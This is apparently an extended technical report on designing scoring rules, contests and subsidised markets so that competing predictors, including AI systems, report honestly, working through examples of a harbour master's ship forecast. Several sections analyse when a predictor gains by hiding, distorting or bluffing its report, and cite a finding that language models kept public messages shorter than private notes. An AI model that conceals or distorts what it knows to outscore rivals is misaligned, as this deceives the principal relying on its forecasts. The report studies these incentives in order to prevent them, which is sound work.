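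Participation payments can attract predictors that know nothing. A predictor that always says 50% scores −1 bit. When the 90% predictor is its only rival, it expects to lose 0.53 a question, so a payment of 0.42 would not make joining worthwhile. Once the 70% predictor has joined, the average rival is weaker and the expected loss falls to 0.32, so the same payment gives the uninformed predictor a profit.

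Lambert and colleagues describe limiting this by having the principal enter the contest with its own estimate and deposit. Forecasters can then gain from the principal's money only by being more accurate than the principal. But if the deposit is small, a forecaster who knows slightly more than the principal may still stay out for fear of losing to better-informed rivals.

A developer that controls the training process can treat silence as a report of 50% and score it. The 70% predictor would then lose 0.53 bits by staying silent and 0.41 by answering honestly. A firm that sells forecasts can refuse such terms, so the principal would have to pay it to take part.

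### Who pays for the research?

The discussion so far has assumed that signals are free. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) describes a paradox that arises when traders must pay for them. If market prices fully reflected everything informed traders knew, anyone could learn it from the price, so those who had paid for the information would earn nothing extra and nobody would pay for it. But then prices would reflect no information, and a single trader could profit by buying some. Neither situation can last. In the paper's model, prices reveal only part of the information, and the advantage of being informed just covers the cost of the information.

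Sealed reports avoid the paradox because nobody can copy a rival's findings before reporting. Suppose each of two predictors starts with nothing but the 50% prior and can buy a signal that is right 80% of the time. The signal raises its expected score from −1 bit to −0.72, a gain of 0.28, whether or not the rival buys one too. If the signal costs the equivalent of 0.10 bits, a predictor's expected result after costs is:

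| | Rival buys a signal | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| It buys a signal | −0.10 | +0.18 |
| It does not | −0.28 | 0 |

Each predictor does better by buying information, whatever the other does, so both buy it and both end up worse off than if neither had. The principal benefits from this prisoner's dilemma. A compulsory zero-sum contest gives each predictor the same incentive to buy information as plain scoring does.

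That outcome does not hold if the predictors are free to leave. Two equally good predictors that both do the research each expect zero from the contest and lose the cost of the research, so they would do better not to take part. The participation payment therefore has to cover the research as well. A predictor could take the payment and skip the research, but under sealed scoring it would give up a gain of 0.28 to save 0.10.

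Even in a compulsory contest, the incentive may lead predictors to gather the wrong information. The score rewards the accuracy of a predictor's own report, regardless of what the principal has already learned from others. Suppose each predictor can buy either weather data that are right 80% of the time or an engine log that is right 60% of the time, at the same price. The weather data are worth 0.28 bits to either predictor and the log is worth 0.03, so both buy the weather data and the harbour master gets the same evidence twice. The incentive is weakest for signals that are informative only in combination. In the coin example, a predictor who had to pay to see one of the two coins would gain nothing from looking, even though the two coins together determine the answer.

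### Letting predictors choose their stakes

A contest can also let each participant decide how much to risk. In the weighted-score wagering mechanism, which Lambert and colleagues introduced in 2008, participant $i$ submits a report $p_i$ and a wager $w_i$. If $W$ is the sum of all the wagers, its net payoff is

$$w_i\left(s(p_i,x)-\frac{\sum_j w_j\,s(p_j,x)}{W}\right).$$

The payoffs add up to zero. The score $s$ lies between 0 and 1, so nobody can lose more than their wager, and most people lose much less. Suppose A wagers 10 on a report of 80% and B wagers 5 on a report of 60%, under the Brier score. A wins 0.40 from B if the ship is on time and pays B 0.93 if it is late.

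Wagers also deal with a weakness of the equal-stakes contest that matters for software because software is easy to copy. With three entrants and equal stakes, a predictor that expects to win can raise its expected winnings by a third by entering again under another name. Under weighted-score wagering, splitting a wager between two names changes nothing. The 2014 paper proves that, for smooth payoff rules, the Brier version is essentially the only mechanism that has this property, treats all participants alike, depends only on relative wagers, and always pays more for getting closer to the true probability.

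The guarantee of honesty, however, holds only for participants with immutable beliefs. The reason is visible when the payoff is rearranged as

$$w_i\left(1-\frac{w_i}{W}\right)\bigl(s(p_i,x)-\text{the others' wager-weighted average score}\bigr).$$

The middle factor grows with the total wagered. If others bet more when the event is not going to happen, a participant's accuracy counts for more in those cases, so its best strategy is to report a slightly lower probability than it believes.

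The 2014 paper illustrates this with three players. The first knows nothing and bets 1 for fun, and the third knows the answer and bets 10. The second bets 10 if it learns for certain that the event will not happen, and otherwise bets nothing. The first player's posterior is 50%, but its best report is 42/85, about 49%. The paper shows that this distortion shrinks in proportion to one over the number of participants. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) removes the distortion by leaving a participant's own wager out of the comparison, but the mechanism can then run a bounded deficit.

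A bigger problem is that predictors may not wager at all. With a common prior and no outside money, the no-trade argument applies again, so nobody can expect to gain by wagering. The 70% predictor would wager nothing against the 90% one. Lambert and colleagues get around this by assuming that people enjoy betting. In their model, well-informed people bet the maximum, and poorly informed people bet the minimum if they enjoy it enough to make up for their losses. That describes a racetrack fairly well, but an AI system would need a substitute for the enjoyment, most obviously the participation payment.

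Participants would also be willing to wager if their beliefs were immutable, meaning that they stuck to them even after learning that others disagreed. *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms* (Chen, Devanur and colleagues) defends this assumption as closer to real behaviour than a common prior, and gives the example of companies whose algorithms bet, within milliseconds, on whether a visitor to a website will respond to an advertisement. It also finds that when people stick to their disagreements, someone else can make a guaranteed profit. Suppose two participants with equal wagers report 60% and 90%. A third who reports 75% with the same stake beats their average Brier score by 0.0225 whether or not the event happens. The third participant needs a good idea of what the other two will report, but no information about the event.

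Assuming that capable AI systems have immutable beliefs is risky, because a system that can work out what a rival's large wager implies will probably do so. Compulsory scoring at fixed stakes doesn't require this assumption.

### When only the winner gets a prize

The dominance proof does not cover contests that reward only the best score. In those contests a predictor can benefit from exaggerating, as in the ship example. In the two-signal example, a tiny exaggeration is enough to give the predictor an advantage.

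Suppose the predictor with the better score wins a prize, with ties settled by a coin toss. If both are honest, each wins half the time. Now suppose one sees "yes" and reports 81% instead of 80%, while the other stays honest. The first then wins whenever the event happens, whether its rival reported 80% or 20%. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%, while its expected Brier score worsens by only 0.0001.

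The rival can exaggerate too, until both predictors report 100% or 0%. In this example, a principal who understands the contest can still infer their signals by reading 100% as "yes". *Probability elicitation, scoring rules, and competition among forecasters* likewise considers how a decision maker should revise probabilities after hearing from competitive forecasters. Decoding the reports this way fails when signals vary in strength and both weak and strong evidence lead to reports near 100%.

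Exaggeration can even help a principal who averages the reports. If two predictors who honestly believe 80% both report 90%, the average moves closer to the 94% that the evidence supports. Witkowski and colleagues cite a 2013 result of this kind, but point out that there are better ways to aggregate reports than simple averaging, and that these can use honest reports.

Contestants do behave this way. Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball results, held on the data science platform Kaggle. The winner modelled both the games and the other competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

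They also prove that a contest that picks its winner without randomness cannot give a strict incentive for honesty. Such a contest can respond to a report in only finitely many ways, because each response only determines which outcomes make the forecaster the winner. There are infinitely many possible reports, so some different reports must lead to the same result, and a forecaster who believes one of them has no reason to report it rather than another.

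Their remedy is a lottery. With $n$ forecasters and a score between 0 and 1, forecaster $i$ wins with probability

$$\frac1n+\frac1n\left(s(p_i,x)-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}s(p_j,x)\right).$$

The term in brackets is the zero-sum score, so honest reporting is again a dominant strategy. This holds even for forecasters who dislike risk, because their reports affect only their chance of winning a single prize. If one predictor says 80%, its only rival says 20% and the event happens, the first wins with probability 80%. With many forecasters, the lottery is close to an equal-chance draw, since nobody's chance can exceed $2/n$ on one event with $n$ forecasters. A large field also reduces the reward for research. Among 100 forecasters, changing a report from 50% to an honest 80% adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of winning.

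A second version holds a lottery for each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries, which picks out the best forecaster if there are enough independent events. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *WOMAC* that the number of events needed grows like $n\log n$, compared with $\log n$ for an ordinary contest among honest forecasters. They know of no serious competition that has adopted a lottery.

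*WOMAC* attributes the problem to luck. A forecaster who gives 6% to an event with a true probability of 5% scores badly if it happens, and a worse forecaster may win. The paper proves that if organisers could score forecasters against the true probabilities, honesty would be an equilibrium under a broad range of conditions, even with a single winner. Since nobody knows the true probabilities, it proposes scoring each forecaster against the best available combination of the other forecasters' predictions, using past outcomes to decide how to combine them. On real forecasting data, these scores predicted later performance better than ordinary scores did. The paper does not prove that this practical version makes honesty optimal.

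That substitute could be worse than the problem when forecasters hold private information, because a forecaster with evidence that nobody else has would be compared with a crowd that lacks it. In the two-signal example, a predictor that has seen "yes" expects its rival to report 80% with probability 0.68 and 20% otherwise. If it were scored against the rival's report, it would minimize its expected squared error by reporting 61% instead of its honest 80%. With many independent forecasters, the combined prediction would be close to the truth and the distortion would fade. But scoring against the actual outcome is safer when there are only two or three AI systems and each has its own evidence.

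## When does a predictor gain by hiding or distorting what it knows because rivals will see its report?

Sealed reports keep predictors honest because no predictor can influence a rival's report. That reason no longer applies if a rival sees a predictor's report before making its own. The predictor still gains from being accurate, but an honest report now also gives the rival evidence, and in a zero-sum contest anything that improves the rival's score lowers the predictor's. Whether honesty is still the best strategy depends on how the two predictors' private signals combine.

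### What the first report gives away

Suppose two predictors must report under a zero-sum log score, measured in bits. Predictor 1 reports first, and predictor 2 sees that report before making its own. Nobody reports after predictor 2, so its best report is its honest posterior. Predictor 1's choice is harder because predictor 2 can use what its report reveals.

Two quantities from information theory measure what is at stake. The entropy of the outcome $Y$,

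$$H(Y)=-\sum_y \Pr(y)\log_2 \Pr(y),$$

measures uncertainty. It is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. Write $H(Y\mid S)$ for the average entropy that remains after someone sees a signal $S$. An honest forecaster with that signal expects a log score of $-H(Y\mid S)$. The mutual information $I(S;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y\mid S)$ is the average amount of uncertainty that the signal removes. The conditional version, $I(S_2;Y\mid S_1)=H(Y\mid S_1)-H(Y\mid S_1,S_2)$, is the amount that $S_2$ removes for someone who already knows $S_1$.

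Kong and Schoenebeck (2022) prove in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* that a trader in a log-score prediction market earns, on average, the conditional mutual information of what the trader reveals. The calculations below for zero-sum contests use the same quantities but are original to this report.

Compare two plans for predictor 1, assuming that predictor 2 knows which one is in use. Under the first plan, predictor 1 reports its posterior, and different signals lead to different reports. Predictor 2 can then work out $S_1$ and use both signals, so predictor 1 expects

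$$-H(Y\mid S_1)+H(Y\mid S_1,S_2)=-I(S_2;Y\mid S_1).$$

Under the second plan, predictor 1 always reports the prior. Predictor 2 has only its own signal, and predictor 1 expects

$$-H(Y)+H(Y\mid S_2)=-I(S_2;Y).$$

Neither number can be positive, so predictor 1 never expects to win. Its expected loss is what predictor 2's signal $S_2$ adds to predictor 1's signal $S_1$ if predictor 1 reports honestly, or to the prior if it stays silent. Predictor 1 therefore loses less by being honest exactly when $S_2$ adds less to $S_1$ than to the prior, which is what it means for the signals to be substitutes. If they are complements, it loses less by staying silent.

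The first example uses the two 80% signals from the sealed contest. In the second, each predictor sees one of two independent fair bits, and the event happens only if both bits are 1.

| Bits | Two 80% signals | Both bits must be 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty at the start | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Uncertainty after one signal | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Uncertainty after both signals | 0.54 | 0 |
| Cost to predictor 1 of honesty | 0.18 | 0.50 |
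| Cost to predictor 1 of silence | 0.28 | 0.31 |

In the first example, the second signal often repeats the first, so revealing the first does little harm. In the second example, a predictor that knows only its own bit often can't do better than a 50% estimate, and also learning the other bit would give it the answer.

Reporting first lowers a predictor's expected score even when it knows much more than its rival. In the ship example, A expects to win 0.25 bits if the reports are sealed. If B sees A's honest report before making its own, A expects to lose 0.02 bits, because B then has both signals.

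### Symptoms and causes

An identity that Kong and Schoenebeck use explains why the two examples differ:

$$I(S_2;Y)-I(S_2;Y\mid S_1)=I(S_1;S_2)-I(S_1;S_2\mid Y).$$

The left side is how much predictor 1 gains by being honest rather than silent. The right side is how much the two signals reveal about each other, minus how much they reveal about each other once the outcome is known. If the signals' errors are independent given the outcome, the second term on the right is zero and honesty does at least as well as silence; with the 80% signals, honesty is better by 0.10 bits. If the signals are independent of each other before the outcome is known, the first term is zero and silence does at least as well as honesty; with the two bits, silence is better by 0.19 bits.

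*Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2009) gives everyday examples of both. Customers who each know whether their own purchase broke in its first month have evidence about whether the manufacturer used good materials. The quality of the materials is already fixed, and the breakages are effects of it that are independent of each other once the quality is known. Voters who each know their own vote have evidence about who will win an election. The votes cause the outcome, and one vote need not be evidence about another.

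Many questions a principal would ask a forecaster are about future events, where some of the evidence is about causes. It would be unwise to assume that such evidence consists only of substitutes. Real evidence may also fit neither pattern, because signals can be related both before and after the outcome is known.

### Bluffing

The analysis so far assumes that predictor 2 knows predictor 1's plan. Honesty is an equilibrium only if predictor 1 also cannot gain by secretly abandoning honesty while predictor 2 still trusts its reports.

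In the both-bits example, a predictor can gain by lying. Suppose the Brier score is used and predictor 1 has seen a 0, so it knows the event cannot happen. If it honestly reports 0%, predictor 2 does the same, both score 1, and the difference is zero. If it instead reports 50%, as an honest predictor would after seeing a 1, its own score drops to 0.75, but predictor 2 believes the report. Half the time predictor 2 has a 0, reports 0% and scores 1. The other half it has a 1, concludes that both bits are 1, reports 100% and scores 0. Its average is 0.50, so predictor 1 gains 0.25 by lying. Under the log score the gain has no limit, because when predictor 2 has a 1 it gives 0% to what actually happens.

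Honest reporting is therefore not an equilibrium here. Neither is a lie that the rival always believes, since a rival that expects the lie will discount the report. But it can be an equilibrium for predictor 1 to reveal nothing by always reporting the prior of 25%, depending on how predictor 2 would interpret any other report. Suppose predictor 2 takes a report $q$ to mean that predictor 1 saw a 1 with probability $\tfrac{8}{3}q(1-q)$, except that it takes a report of exactly 0% or 100% to mean a 10% chance of this. Under the log score, predictor 1 then does best by repeating the prior if it saw a 0, and cannot do better than repeating it if it saw a 1.

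With the two 80% signals, predictor 1 has no incentive to hide or distort what it knows. Suppose it has seen "yes" and predictor 2 trusts its reports, so predictor 2 would treat a report of 50% as no evidence either way.

| Predictor 1's report | Expected zero-sum log score |
|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | −0.18 |
| 50% | −0.28 |
| 20% | −0.57 |

The lie in the last row misleads predictor 2 and lowers its average score to −1.35. But predictor 1 has to report 20% when it believes 80%, which lowers its own score by more than the lie lowers predictor 2's.

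A predictor in training cannot sign a contract to follow a plan, but *Computing Equilibria of Prediction Markets via Persuasion* (Anunrojwong, Chen and colleagues, 2020) shows that assuming its rival knows the plan is less restrictive than it seems. In a subsidised market where one trader moves first and third and another moves second, the best plan that the first trader could publicly commit to is also, to within a negligible amount, part of an equilibrium without commitment.

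Part of this reasoning carries over to a zero-sum contest. Suppose predictor 2 expects predictor 1 to follow a poor plan, but predictor 1 secretly switches to a better one. Predictor 2 now misreads the reports, so it scores no better than if it had known about the switch. Since the total score is fixed, predictor 1 does at least as well as it would have by announcing the better plan. Predictor 1 therefore has a reason to abandon the poor plan.

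### Hiding and delay in subsidised markets

Most published results on this problem, including all those in the rest of this part, assume a subsidised market with a market scoring rule. The rule pays each trader for how much its report improves on the previous one, and the principal covers the total. A trader who reports only once should be honest, as Anunrojwong and colleagues note, because the previous report's score, which the rule subtracts, is already fixed. A trader who will report again may gain by hiding or distorting what it knows in its first report.

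In the three-turn market, the middle trader receives its own score minus the score of the first report, which is exactly predictor 2's zero-sum score in the two-report contest. So the plan that minimises the middle trader's profit also minimises predictor 1's loss in the contest. Chen and colleagues show that, under the log score, this plan is to report honestly if the signals are independent given the outcome, and to stay silent if the signals are independent of each other and the market opens at the prior. The paper proves both results for a subsidised market, but neither depends on the subsidy.

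Whether traders are honest before their last turn depends on how their signals are related. In the market, a trader should be honest on its last turn, but the first trader knows that it will have another turn. If signals are independent given the outcome, it is an equilibrium for every trader to report its honest posterior on its first turn. This is the only equilibrium if every possible signal changes the trader's belief and no two signals lead to the same belief. If signals are instead independent without conditioning on the outcome, honesty from the start is not an equilibrium when anyone trades more than once, provided that each trader's signal would still be informative to someone who knew all the others.

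The both-bits example fails that last condition, because the other bit is irrelevant to a trader who knows that one bit is 0. Chen and colleagues analyse it separately, as a bet on two coins both landing heads, and they allow the first trader only two moves, an honest bet or a bet as if its coin had landed heads. With fair coins, under their formula, the first trader bets honestly two-thirds of the time and as if it had heads the other third. A second trader who has heads and sees a bet that signals heads then moves the price to 75%, not 100%. In the zero-sum contest, predictor 1 would lose an average of 0.40 bits with this mixture. It would lose more by being honest, but only 0.31 if it were free to stay silent.

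The theorem for independent signals comes from work by Stanko Dimitrov and Rahul Sami. *Gaming Prediction Markets* merged that work with separate work on signals that are independent given the outcome. Dimitrov and Sami studied traders who consider later payments as well as the payment for their current report. When such traders can keep trading indefinitely, no equilibrium is certain to bring out all the information in a finite number of trades. Suppose one did, and the last two informative trades were honest. The trader making the first of them could bluff instead, let the other trader respond to the bluff, and then correct the price at a profit.

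*Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) extends the analysis to other strictly proper scoring rules and to any number of traders. It defines substitutes and complements by what information is worth under the scoring rule in use. In its example, a barometer reading and a cloudy sky are substitutes for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella. Temperature and dew point are complements, since neither alone helps much to predict rain, but rain is likely when the two are close.

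If the signals are strict substitutes, and remain so even when traders reveal them only partially or with added noise, then traders rush to disclose in every equilibrium. If the signals are strict complements in the same sense, traders wait as long as they can in every equilibrium that rules out empty threats. Both theorems also assume that others can infer signals from honest reports. There are converses too. For example, if the signals are not substitutes in this strong sense, then for some order of trading there is no equilibrium in which everyone rushes.

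A single signal can contain both kinds of information. Chen and Waggoner describe an event with two parts. Both traders know the first part, so revealing it tells a rival nothing new. The second part depends on whether their private coins match, so knowing one coin makes the other more valuable. Kong and Schoenebeck mention their earlier work, in which even a one-bit signal contains both kinds, and its owner prefers to release part of it immediately and the rest at the end. Describing a predictor as either honest or silent is therefore too coarse for many realistic signals.

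Delay in these markets is also a milder problem than hiding in the two-report contest. A trader who waits expects to profit from its signal later, so the principal gets the information by the time the market closes. In the two-report contest, Predictor 1 has no later turn, so if it hides its signal, the principal never gets it.

The two settings also differ in who wants to go first. Chen and colleagues study a market with two traders who each report once, and let one of them choose whether to go first or second. That trader goes first if the two traders' signals are independent given the outcome, and second if the signals are independent of each other and the market opens at the prior. In the zero-sum contest, the predictor who goes first never has a positive expected score, so an equally well-informed predictor would always choose to go second.

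### The scoring rule can reverse the answer

Signals that are independent given the outcome are always substitutes under the log score, but not always under the Brier score. Chen and Waggoner show this with an event that has a 90% prior and two signals that are each right 80% of the time. One "no" lowers the probability only to 69%, while two lower it to 36%. The score losses below, for predictor 1 in the zero-sum contest, are an original calculation.

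| | Log score, in bits | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of honesty | 0.085 | 0.019 |
| Cost of silence | 0.105 | 0.015 |

With the same evidence, predictor 1 prefers honesty to silence under the log score, but the Brier score reverses this preference. The log score is more sensitive to differences between forecasts near certainty. A first "yes", which raises the probability from 90% to 97%, therefore accounts for about 41% of a first signal's average value under the log score but only 26% under the Brier score. Under the Brier score, more than half of a second signal's average value comes from the one case in ten where two "no" signals outweigh the prior.

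A principal could try to choose a rule that makes the signals substitutes. Chen and Waggoner suggest a rule whose expected score curves sharply near the prior and flattens further out, so that the first piece of evidence raises the expected score the most. To do this, the principal needs to know roughly what the prior is and how far the signals will move it.

For some evidence, no proper scoring rule prevents hiding. If two independent bits are each 1 with a probability between 25% and 75%, and the event is that they differ, the bits are complements under every proper scoring rule. The matching coins are the same case with the event reversed. Chen and Waggoner prove that, unless the signals partly duplicate each other, there is always some rule that makes them complements and so encourages hiding.

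### Sealed, sequential or repeated reports

The next table shows how much uncertainty, in bits, the principal has left under different designs in the two main examples. The values apply if predictors are scored with the log score and predictor 1 chooses whichever of honesty and silence lowers its score less whenever a rival will see its report.

| Design | Two 80% signals | Both bits must be 1 |
|---|---|---|
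| Sealed, principal uses one report | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Sealed, principal combines both correctly | 0.54 | 0 |
| Sequential, principal uses the last report | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Subsidised market with a third turn, principal uses the last report | 0.54 | 0 |

Sealed reports do as well as any other design in both columns, but only if the principal can combine them. In the both-bits example, two honest reports of 50% mean that the event is certain. A principal who averages them gets 50%, and so does one who uses the formula for independent errors but wrongly assumes a prior of 50%. The predictors may know how to combine their evidence when the principal does not, but sealing the reports prevents them from using that knowledge.

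When predictors report in sequence, predictor 2 has every reason to combine the information well, but predictor 1 may hide its evidence. Drawing the order at random makes the contest fair to equally good predictors, but once predictor 1 knows it is going first, it has the same reason to hide its evidence as before. With more predictors, this incentive weakens with each later position and disappears for the last predictor, because the report in position $k$ among $n$ predictors reaches only $n-k$ later rivals, and each rival's score counts for only $1/(n-1)$ in the comparison.

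The principal could score each predictor only against the one before it. A predictor that reports once would then report honestly whatever its place in the order, but the scores would no longer add up to zero, and the principal would have to make up the difference.

Repeated reports give predictors time to respond to each other, but make the early numbers hard to trust. A price that hasn't moved might mean that nobody knows anything, or that everybody is waiting. Kong and Schoenebeck give a condition under which the principal can tell which. If the signals are independent given the outcome, and none of the $n$ predictors has more than $\varepsilon$ bits left to add, then together they have at most $n\varepsilon$ left. Five predictors with at most 0.01 bits each could add no more than 0.05 bits. The bound fails for the matching coins because they are not independent given the outcome.

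To discourage waiting, Chen and colleagues suggest shrinking the gains and losses from later trades by a constant factor per round. For two traders with independent signals, they prove that the market's expected distance from the fully informed probability then falls exponentially with the number of rounds. The speed depends on how complementary the signals are, and there is no guarantee if the measure of complementarity reaches zero. *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* points out that Dimitrov and Sami, who introduced the idea, gave no general conditions for avoiding this. Its own theorem doesn't use the measure. It shows that in a subsidised market with unlimited turns, all the information comes out in the limit, with or without discounting, for a broad class of questions that includes the both-bits event. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes,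 so it doesn't guarantee that the harbour master will have the full information by a deadline.

A zero-sum contest could also let predictors talk freely and score only a final sealed report from each. The final reports would be honest, but the conversation beforehand would probably be of little use, because with two predictors any message that improves the rival's forecast lowers the sender's score by as much as it raises the rival's. Language models seem to be guarded even when the principal subsidises the market. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) found that in 99% of markets where the models could post messages, their public statements were on average shorter than their private notes.

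A more promising combination is to hide the predictors' reports from one another, score the predictors against each other, and then pass all the reports to a separate system that the principal scores only on its own accuracy. The predictors' scores don't depend on that system's output, so they gain nothing by misleading it. The system's score gives it an incentive to combine the reports well, and it can learn how from past questions if the evidence fits together in a similar way each time.

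## How do noise traders and subsidies pay for private information?

Informed predictors can all expect a profit only if somebody else expects a loss. In financial markets the losers are often noise traders, who buy and sell because they need cash, want to save, or enjoy betting. *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) quotes an old description in which a market maker, a dealer who always offers to buy and to sell, stays in business only by gaining more from noise traders than it loses to informed ones. The principal can also take the loss by paying a subsidy.

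Noise traders and subsidies both get around the no-trade theorem because informed participants no longer have to profit at each other's expense. They differ in how much they cost, whether the losers can leave, and how much private information they bring out.

### An insider among noise traders

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) models an asset whose true value $v$ is normally distributed with mean $p_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_v$. One insider knows $v$ and chooses an order $x$, which is negative for a sale. Noise traders place a random net order $u$ with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_u$. Market makers see only the total, $x+u$, and compete until the price equals the asset's expected value given that total. The noise hides the insider's order because market makers can't tell whether a large total comes from the insider or the noise traders.

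Suppose the market makers set the price at $p_0+\lambda(x+u)$, where $\lambda$ is the amount by which one extra share moves it. The noise averages zero, so the insider expects a profit of

$$(v-p_0-\lambda x)\,x,$$

which is largest at $x=(v-p_0)/(2\lambda)$. A bigger order would push the price too far against the insider. The market makers need the $\lambda$ that makes the price right on average, which is the slope from regressing $v$ on the total order. Putting the insider's order into that regression and solving gives

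$$\lambda=\frac{\sigma_v}{2\sigma_u},\qquad x=\frac{\sigma_u}{\sigma_v}(v-p_0).$$

The insider's average profit is then $\tfrac12\sigma_v\sigma_u$, half the product of the two standard deviations. The noise traders lose that amount, and the market makers break even. For someone who sees the price, the remaining variance of the asset's value is $\tfrac12\sigma_v^2$, so the price reveals half of what the insider knows.

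The numbers below are for an asset whose value has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, in a case where the true value is 60.

| Standard deviation of noise orders | Insider buys | Average price | Insider's profit | Variance left, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 share | 1 share | 55 | 5 | 50 |
| 100 shares | 100 shares | 55 | 500 | 50 |
| 200 shares | 200 shares | 55 | 1,000 | 50 |

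The last column doesn't change because two effects cancel. More noise would make the price less informative if the insider traded the same amount, but the insider trades more because the added noise helps hide the trades. Kyle notes that the effects would no longer cancel if the insider disliked risk.

So even a tiny amount of noise gets half the information into the price. With no noise, the market makers would see the insider's order exactly. If they could infer the asset's value from the order and charged that value, an insider who knew the asset was worth 60 would do better to place the order they associate with a value of 55 and pay 55. When the value can fall anywhere between two limits, this incentive to mislead rules out any informative trade, and the price stays at 50, as the no-trade theorem predicts.

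The jump from half to nothing depends on an insider who will act for any expected profit, however small. If learning $v$ costs 300, nobody will learn it unless the noise has a standard deviation of at least 60 shares, the level at which the insider's expected profit is $\tfrac12\times10\times60=300$. In this model, the noise traders' losses pay for the research, but losses beyond that point don't make the price any more informative.

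More time to trade lets the price reveal more of the insider's information. Kyle also lets the insider trade repeatedly over a day, and the insider spreads out its orders to avoid moving the price too early. With continuous trading, information enters the price at a constant rate, so half the variance is left at the middle of the session and none at the close. The insider's average profit doubles to $\sigma_v\sigma_u$, or 1,000 in the example with 100 shares of noise, and the noise traders pay all of it.

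### When the losers can leave

Kyle's noise traders place the same orders regardless of cost. In *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, Glosten and Milgrom (1985) let them react to the price. A dealer posts an ask price, at which it will sell one share, and a bid price, at which it will buy one. Customers arrive one at a time and buy, sell or leave. Some are insiders, and the others are liquidity traders, who want cash now or savings for later. The dealer cannot tell them apart, so it breaks even only if the ask equals the share's expected value given that the next customer wants to buy.

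In their example, a share is worth either 1 or 11. Suppose both values are equally likely, 30% of customers are insiders who know the true value, and the rest are liquidity traders who buy or sell with equal chance at any price. The next customer buys 65% of the time if the share is worth 11 and 35% of the time if it is worth 1. A purchase therefore raises the probability of the high value from 50% to 65%, and the break-even ask is 7.50. By the same reasoning, the bid is 4.50. Liquidity traders pay 1.50 more than the average value of 6 when they buy and get 1.50 less when they sell, which covers the dealer's losses to the insiders.

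Every trade also moves the dealer's estimate, so the price gradually comes to reflect what the insiders know. When insiders are few, doubling their share of the customers roughly doubles the initial gap between bid and ask, but the price then reflects nearly all of their information after about a quarter as many trades.

In another version of the example, high prices deter liquidity buyers. Their chance of buying falls steadily as the ask rises, and reaches zero when the ask is twice the share's expected value. Suppose the share has a 20% chance of being worth 11, which makes its expected value 3. If 20% of customers are insiders, the dealer can break even with an ask of 4.08. If 30% are insiders, the dealer can't break even at any ask, because each increase drives away liquidity buyers faster than it reduces the loss to insiders. The dealer therefore stops selling. It can still buy at a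 bid of about 1.98 in this example, but Glosten and Milgrom describe a variant in which both sides of the market close.

A closed market tends to stay closed because, without trades, the dealer learns nothing about what the insiders know and remains wary of them until news arrives from somewhere else. Glosten and Milgrom point out that everyone could be better off if the dealer took losses on some trades and recovered them on others, because the early trades would bring out information that later customers could use. Competition prevents a dealer from doing this, but a principal with a budget can do it.

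A voluntary zero-sum contest unravels in the same way, as its weakest predictors leave. Better-informed top predictors make this worse, just as a larger share of insiders does for the dealer.

### Paying with a market scoring rule

*Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) addresses two failures of ordinary betting markets. One is the no-trade problem, and the other is that if only one person knows anything about a question, that person has nobody to trade with. Hanson's market scoring rule deals with both by having the principal take the other side of every bet.

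The principal opens with a forecast $p_0$. Anyone may then replace the current forecast $p_{t-1}$ with a new one, $p_t$, and receives

$$s(p_t,x)-s(p_{t-1},x)$$

once the outcome $x$ is known. When these payments are added up, every forecast between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The principal's total bill is therefore

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[s(p_t,x)-s(p_{t-1},x)\bigr]=s(p_T,x)-s(p_0,x),$$

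however many people took part and however often they changed the forecast.

The usual choice for $s$ is $b$ times the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome, where $b$ sets the size of the stakes. Suppose the harbour master opens at 50% with $b=100$. A uses its weather data to move the forecast to 80%, and B combines this with the engine log and moves it to 6/7, or about 86%.

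| | Ship on time | Ship late |
|---|---|---|
| A receives | +47.00 | −91.63 |
| B receives | +6.90 | −33.65 |
| Harbour master receives | −53.90 | +125.28 |

At the final probability of 6/7, the harbour master expects to pay 28.30. A expects to receive about 27.20 of this and B about 1.11. Both predictors expect to gain under the same final belief, which was impossible when they could only win from each other.

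The rule can also run as a market in shares that pay 1 if a given outcome happens. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, derives the prices that correspond to the logarithmic score. Let $a_i$ be the number of shares in outcome $i$ that the principal has sold. Adding up the price over each small purchase gives the cost function

$$C(a)=b\ln\sum_{i}e^{a_i/b},$$

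and a trader pays the difference between its values after and before the purchase. The current price of a share in outcome $i$ is $e^{a_i/b}$ divided by the same sum. To move "on time" from 50% to 80%, A buys 138.63 shares for 91.63. If the ship is on time, the shares pay 138.63 and A has gained 47.00; if it is late, A has lost the 91.63. These are the payoffs in the table.

If the principal starts with equal probabilities for $n$ outcomes, it can lose at most $b\ln n$, the bound that Chen and colleagues give. It loses this much when the final forecast gives 100% to the right answer. With $b=100$, the limit is 69 for two outcomes, 139 for four and 208 for eight. An uneven start raises the limit. A principal that opens at 90% on one of two outcomes loses 230 if traders become certain of the other outcome and are right. But this should happen only one time in ten, and the principal's expected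 loss is at most 33, less than the 69 for an even start.

A market scoring rule also discourages duplicate research. In the sealed contest, both predictors bought the weather data. Under the market scoring rule, once A has disclosed the weather data, a second copy earns B nothing, while the log earns an average of 1.29 when $b=100$. B will buy the log if it costs less than that. If it costs more, the harbour master can raise $b$, but must then pay A more too.

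### When does the price absorb everything?

The subsidy gives traders a reason to act on their information, but traders with several turns may still delay or bluff. *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* proves the strongest result on the eventual outcome of such trading.

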